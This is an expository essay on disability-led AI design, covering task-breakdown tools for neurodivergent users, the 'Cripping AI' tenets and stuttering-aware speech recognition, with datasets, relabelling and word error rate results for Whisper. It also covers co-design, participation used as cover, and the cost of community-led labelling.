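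Rizvi describes an online communication course for people in the computer industry who work with autistic colleagues. One of its videos is about stimming, the repeated movements that many autistic people use to calm themselves. In it, a woman twirls her hair as she talks to a colleague, and she becomes overwhelmed when he remarks on it. The video is meant to teach people in the colleague's position, who could easily have said nothing.

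Courses like this depend on people's willingness to learn. Many hearing islanders on Martha's Vineyard had deaf relatives or neighbours and used signing every day. An office worker with one autistic colleague may forget the course within a month, and the stranger who interviews that colleague for her next job won't have taken it. So this goal is a good reason to stop putting all the work on the disabled person, but it can't replace tools that she controls.

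### Supporting what the user already wants to do

Goblin Tools is a set of small AI programs that the Belgian developer Bram De Buyser made mainly for neurodivergent people. The best known one breaks a task into steps. A user types "clean the kitchen" and gets a list that might begin with clearing the table. If that step is still too much, the program can break it down too. A setting marked with chilli peppers controls how detailed the steps are.

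EndeavorRx, the attention game, also helps people who find it hard to get things done, but its main trial measured success with a computer test of attention. Users of Goblin Tools decide for themselves whether the kitchen is clean enough, and the tool doesn't measure their attention. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation* (Markelius, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) mentions Goblin Tools among the tools that disabled students use in their academic work. Their use of it is a good sign, but it doesn't show how much the tool helps or whom it fails.

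Sensory overload, in which noise, light or smells become unbearable, suits the same approach. If an autistic man finds his supermarket overwhelming, for example, software could record which visits go badly, identify the music and evening crowds as the cause, and suggest a quieter hour, instead of trying to train him to tolerate the shop. He sets the aim, and he can judge the result by whether he comes home with his shopping. But the shop stays just as loud, and a detailed record of his distress could harm him if an employer or insurer obtained it.

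Markelius and colleagues applied this goal to university life. They used interviews and focus groups at Cambridge to ask disabled students and staff whether a robot could help students ask for the changes they need. British universities have a legal duty to make reasonable adjustments, such as letting a student use recordings of lectures. Students may have to ask for that adjustment repeatedly, even when it is in their official support document. Participants thought a robot could point students to the right office, keep them company while they study or let them rehearse a request, but they doubted that it could show empathy and worried about trust.

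A robot that helps a student make the same request for the fourth time is still useful to her. But students would be poorly served if the university bought robots and kept ignoring their requests.

### What would "cripping" AI involve?

*Cripping AI* is the most ambitious of these proposals because it covers how developers choose goals and judge knowledge, as well as what they build. The first of its three principles is to expose the politics of disability, meaning who has the power to say what is normal. The second is to honour "cripistemologies", the knowledge people gain by living with a disability. The third is to respect "crip labour", the often unnoticed work that disabled people do to make things accessible.

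The tenets would change the design of an app for people with myalgic encephalomyelitis, the exhausting illness that Susan Wendell has. A conventional fitness app counts steps, sets a higher target each week and treats a day in bed as a lapse. Under the first tenet, developers would ask who decided that energy should be steady or rising. Under the second, they would learn from patients, many of whom "pace" themselves by stopping before they feel tired, because overdoing it can make them ill for days. Under the third, they would check how much effort the app takes to use on a bad day, since an app that requires twelve answers about symptoms would be hardest to use for the people who need it most.

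The tenets are more useful for raising questions than for settling them. Patients' knowledge can improve the app only if they do the work of recording it. *Cripping AI* offers no rule for deciding how much of this work to ask of them, and presents itself as a starting point rather than a method. It also acknowledges that some disabled people don't want to be called "crip", and that none of its four authors is deaf or blind, although two of its three case studies concern deafness and blindness. One author stutters, and the third case study, about stuttering, applies the tenets most fully.

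### Redesigning a stuttering tool

Suppose a company has an app that counts people's stutters to train them to stutter less. If it decided instead to build a voice assistant that understands people who stutter and doesn't interrupt them, it would have to change almost every part of the system.

| Part | Training app | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Short clips, or passages read aloud | Conversations and voice commands |
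| Labels | The kind of stutter a listener hears | What the person said, what they meant, and silent struggles to speak |
| Objective | Fewer stutters | Fewer wrong words and fewer interruptions |
| Test | Stutters per minute, before and after | Whether the person can finish a request and get the right result |

AImpower, a Californian non-profit organisation, has done much of the work on the first two rows. Shaomei Wu, who stutters, guides its research.

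**Data.** People stutter differently depending on who they are talking to and why, so how someone reads a passage to a researcher is a poor guide to how they talk in a meeting. Li and Wu's *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* describes how StammerTalk, a community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, collected and curated its own recordings. *Our Collective Voices* reports that they collected 50 hours of speech from 72 people. The speakers talked freely with one another and read out voice commands, because those are the two situations in which they most often use speech technology. AImpower has since recorded 51 English speakers in a similar way.

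**Labels.** People who stutter disputed the labels in SEP-28k, an English dataset of three-second podcast clips. According to *SEP-28k* (2021), at least three people labelled each clip. They were trained with written descriptions and examples but were not clinicians. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.62 for repeated words but only 0.25 for blocks, in which the speaker cannot get a word out, and 0.11 for stretched sounds.

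For *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025), Charan Sridhar, who stutters, listened to 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels of 653, or 25%. This was one person's judgement, but he mostly chose clips on which the original labellers had all agreed about the kind of stutter, so he was not simply picking the hardest cases. He removed the label for a stretched sound from 288 clips and added it to only 35. Many of the labels he removed marked moments when someone was thinking, such as a long "um" before answering a question.

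Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, then worked out new labelling rules with Sridhar, another AI specialist who stutters and two speech therapists, one of whom stutters. In one recording, a man seemed to stretch the "h" in "how", but Sridhar called it a block because the man was stuck, even though he was making noise. Sridhar compared a stretched sound to pushing a heavy door slowly open, and a block to bumping repeatedly into a jammed door.

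But personal experience did not produce a single right answer. Sridhar heard a slight block in one clip, and Wu could not hear it even after replaying the clip. One speaker was unsure how to label her own speech. So the team has one person label a recording and others review it in turn, rather than taking a majority vote, and it treats some disagreements as legitimate.

The new rules also let one transcript record both what a person said and what they meant to say. When someone repeats the start of "prepare", the labeller puts the repeated sounds in brackets and writes the whole word after them. Deleting everything in brackets leaves the intended words, while deleting only the brackets and codes leaves the speech as it was spoken. The rules also require labellers to listen to the gaps between words. Developers often cut out silence before training a speech recogniser, which removes silent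 blocks. Tang and colleagues blame this practice for much of the interrupting.

**Objective.** Developers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

The result depends on which transcript counts as correct. Sridhar and Wu give the example of a speaker who says "when when are you guys getting".

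| What the recogniser writes | Error rate against the words meant | Error rate against the words spoken |
|---|---|---|
| when are you guys getting | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| when when are you guys getting | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |

Each version is perfect by one standard and wrong by the other. Sridhar and Wu used both standards to compare two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on the podcast clips.

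| Result | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, fluent speech | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| Word error rate, stuttered speech, against the words meant | 48.9% | 42.0% |
| Word error rate, stuttered speech, against the words spoken | 43.5% | 41.4% |
| Stuttered clips for which it invented text | 14% | 2.9% |

Error rates were high even for fluent speech because three-second clips are hard for any recogniser. Version 3 was better on every row but worse at writing down repeated words, producing "just" where version 2 wrote "j-j-j-j-j-just". This is an improvement for a voice assistant but a loss for a speaker who wants her stutter in the record. Both versions also invented some insulting text, occasionally turning a repeated sound into animal noises.

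These tests ended in February 2025, and stronger recognisers have appeared since. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026) trains several newer ones on artificial copies of StammerTalk's recordings, alone or together with the originals. In a third version, the recognisers train first on another set of artificial stuttering, then on the copies and originals together. Only the training data differ, so comparing the first two versions is a fair test of the effect of adding the real recordings.

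Tuning an existing system can help a great deal. In a 2023 study of voice commands and dictation by 91 people who stutter, Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple made the system wait longer for people to finish speaking, adjusted how it chose between possible words, and removed repetitions from the text. The word error rate fell from 25.4% to 9.9%, and the system cut people off 79% less often. Further training on StammerTalk's recordings also significantly improved Whisper's recognition of stuttered Mandarin.

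Making the assistant wait longer would make it slower to answer everyone else. The company could let each user set the delay, but the people the assistant interrupts most would then have to find the setting themselves.

When the company tests the assistant, it should report results separately for different kinds of stuttering, because a low average error rate could hide failures for people with long blocks. It should also count how often people complete a request without repeating themselves, and ask people who stutter what they want, because that depends on the situation. Tang and colleagues showed four speakers different transcripts of their own speech. For voice commands and texts to friends, the speakers mostly cared that their meaning came across. With strangers, some wanted captions that kept the stutter. One woman wished she had an accurate record of a job interview in which her stutter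 was mistaken for incompetence.

That preference may be less common than AImpower's work suggests. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists for *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026). The people who stutter generally found transcripts of what they meant more useful than word-for-word ones, while the therapists preferred word-for-word transcripts for their clinical work. Some people who stutter also asked for an app with exercises to control their stutter.

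Recruitment may explain part of the difference. Toyin and colleagues found their respondents partly through therapists, who are likely to know people working on their fluency. AImpower's collaborators came largely from stuttering groups and campaigns, whose members are more likely to be comfortable stuttering in public. Neither group represents everyone who stutters. Their views together are good grounds for letting speakers choose word-for-word captions, but weak grounds for making them the default. The two groups agree on the problem the voice assistant is meant to solve, since Toyin and colleagues' respondents also complained that assistants stop listening when they block.

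### Deciding not to build something

Sometimes it is better to stop developing a tool than to redesign it. Andrew Begel and colleagues at Microsoft described such a case in 2020. They had designed a video-calling program for autistic adults that included an "Expressiveness Mirror", which analysed the user's face during a call and showed how a non-autistic person might read it. It used emojis for six emotions and a bar for how expressive the user was being. The mirror resembled the app that exhausted Priya, the imaginary accountant, but it tracked expressions instead of gaze.

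Early versions, in which a researcher secretly did the work that the AI would later do, went well. This is a common way to test an idea before spending money on it. When autistic people tried a version with real software, they criticised it and did not find it useful. Begel and colleagues ended the project and published an account of what had gone wrong.

They learned that having a human play the part of the AI can make an idea look better than it is, because the human makes fewer and more sensible mistakes than the AI would. They also found that autistic participants responded differently to a rough prototype than to a working one, so approval of a rough prototype is weak evidence that people will like the product. They mainly concluded that autistic people should have been involved throughout development, not only as testers.

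Better software might have resolved some of the complaints, but not the question of why the autistic caller should be the one to watch her face. Wang and colleagues cite scholars who go further and argue that some systems are unethical even if they work equally well for everyone. A program that secretly rated job applicants' faces for signs of autism would be a clear example. The mirror is a less clear case, because an adult could switch it on privately and might find it interesting. Its users' lack of interest was reason enough to drop it, whether or not it would always be wrong to build one.

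Companies seldom publish accounts like this, so it is impossible to say how often criticism from disabled people ends a project. Publishing more of them would keep other teams from building the same mirror.

### Consultation, co-design and control

Most developers now say they involve disabled people, but involvement can give disabled people very different amounts of power. In consultation, they answer questions and the developer decides what to do with the answers. In co-design, they help make the system, though often for a purpose someone else has chosen. If they control the data, they can decide who uses it and for what, and they can refuse.

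Giving disabled people more power over design doesn't always produce a better product. Apple made its improvements after a survey of 61 people who stutter, who said that speech systems often interrupted or misunderstood them. Consultation was enough in that case because the answer was clear and the company acted on it. It is less likely to be enough when a company has reasons to ignore the answer, or when nobody can put the problem into a questionnaire. Tang and colleagues learned how a block differs from a stretched sound only by listening to recordings together with people who experience both.

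Control over speech recordings matters most after they are made, because a company could take speech that people gave to improve a voice assistant and use it to screen callers for stuttering. For *Govern With, Not For*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight advocates and surveyed 149 people who stutter, 83 in China and 66 in the United States. In both countries, people preferred uses that would help others who stutter, such as better speech recognition, to commercial or unexplained ones. They wanted regular updates on how their recordings were being used and continuing control over them, not just a consent form at the start. AImpower has begun to appoint community members, including a therapist and a man who contributed his own speech, as stewards who can review and change the labels.

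There is some evidence that involving disabled people changes results. Without Sridhar, the mistaken labels might have gone unnoticed in a dataset that many researchers use. He and Wu also thought it worth testing how well Whisper transcribes repeated words, and found that it had become worse. *Cripping AI* describes another project, in which researchers asked blind people what they wanted to know about products, then relabelled photographs to include that information.

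The questions and labels in these examples are better, but Tang and colleagues did not train a recogniser on their labels, so it is still unknown whether they lead to fewer interruptions. Much of the evidence on stuttering also comes from one small network. Sridhar relabelled the clips, co-wrote the study about them and then helped draw up the new rules, and Wu is an author of nearly all of AImpower's research. This overlap is a natural result of putting people who stutter in charge, but other groups should repeat the work.

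### When participation is a cover

Suppose a company that makes an eye-contact game appoints six autistic advisers. They choose the colour of the game's camels and ask for a quieter chime. Four of them also say that the game should not reward eye contact, but the company keeps the rewards. The company then says on its website that it designed the game with autistic people. This is true, but it gives buyers the impression that autistic people approve of the game's goal.

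Spiel argues that even in participatory design, researchers often control what a technology is for. Markelius and colleagues also warn against co-design that uses disabled people's work to advance the idea of treating them. Their own study is a mild example of the problem Spiel describes, because the researchers chose social robots before they spoke to the students. But they did ask whether a robot would help, not just what it should look like.

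The stage at which people take part in a project can indicate how much influence they have, since someone may provide recordings without having any say in what they are used for. Toyin and colleagues examined 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech and found that fewer than 20% reported working with people who stutter or with therapists. These groups helped prepare data in 24 papers but helped evaluate the results in only seven.

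A buyer or funder could ask a company what its advisers opposed and what happened next. If the company can name a feature it dropped or a goal it changed in response, it has given its advisers some power. A company whose advisers have never objected to anything may have chosen them because they were unlikely to object, although advisers and developers do sometimes agree from the start.

### Cost, conflict and the wish to pass

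Involving people properly is expensive. One of Tang and colleagues' participants said that counting rapid repetitions can mean listening to a clip many times. If three people in turn review the same 50 hours of speech, and each needs ten hours per hour of recording, the job takes 1,500 hours and costs $45,000 at $30 an hour. That is a small sum for a large technology company but could be too much for a community group. Li and colleagues note that such groups also struggle to provide the continuing updates and control that contributors want. The cost is therefore a better reason for companies to fund community-led work than to leave it out.

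Disabled people's needs can also conflict. *Cripping AI* notes that in a video meeting, a blind person may want to keep their camera off for privacy while a deaf colleague needs to see them. Captions can cause a similar conflict when a woman who stutters wants every repetition in the text but a deaf colleague finds that text hard to follow. Software could produce both a full version and a shorter one and let each reader choose. That would help the deaf reader, but the speaker would no longer decide how she appears. A reasonable compromise would be to show readers the full version first and let those who need the shorter one switch to it.

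Some disagreements are about the goal itself, as the surveys about cure show. *STEAMROLLER* describes a system that turns stuttered speech into fluent speech in real time by transcribing the speaker's words, repairing the text with several AI agents, and reading out the result in a synthetic voice. Its users reported strong satisfaction. Goblin Tools also includes a program that rewrites blunt messages in a more polite or professional tone, which an autistic employee could use to sound less autistic.

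*Cripping AI* asks whether AI should give autistic workers advice on fitting in, and proposes changing the workplace instead, for example with systems that help non-autistic colleagues understand autistic ones. That is a good aim for an employer, but it doesn't much help someone who has an interview on Monday. Developers who say they follow disabled people's wishes can't consistently refuse to help her, because that would put a principle about society ahead of what she wants. They can offer an advice tool that stays off until she turns it on, keep its results from her employer, and avoid telling her that her ordinary way of talking is a mistake. An employer who required workers to use the same tool would be imposing non-autistic norms on them.

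Finally, inclusive design can shift work onto the people it is supposed to help. Many systems adapt to unusual speech only after the user supplies recordings, as Dimitri Kanevsky did for Google's Parrotron. *Cripping AI* warns that relying on this personal tuning makes accessibility the user's job and can distract companies from improving the general system. The work can also be upsetting, because many people who stutter find it painful to listen to themselves.

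Many are nevertheless willing to contribute. Toyin and colleagues' respondents were keen to donate recordings, and some of AImpower's contributors found the conversations rewarding because they were talking to other people who stutter. But their willingness doesn't justify leaving them unpaid. Li and colleagues paid people 20 yuan or $10 for a survey of about 15 minutes, while Toyin and colleagues paid their respondents nothing. A company that will earn money from a better voice assistant can afford to hire people who stutter to make and label the recordings.
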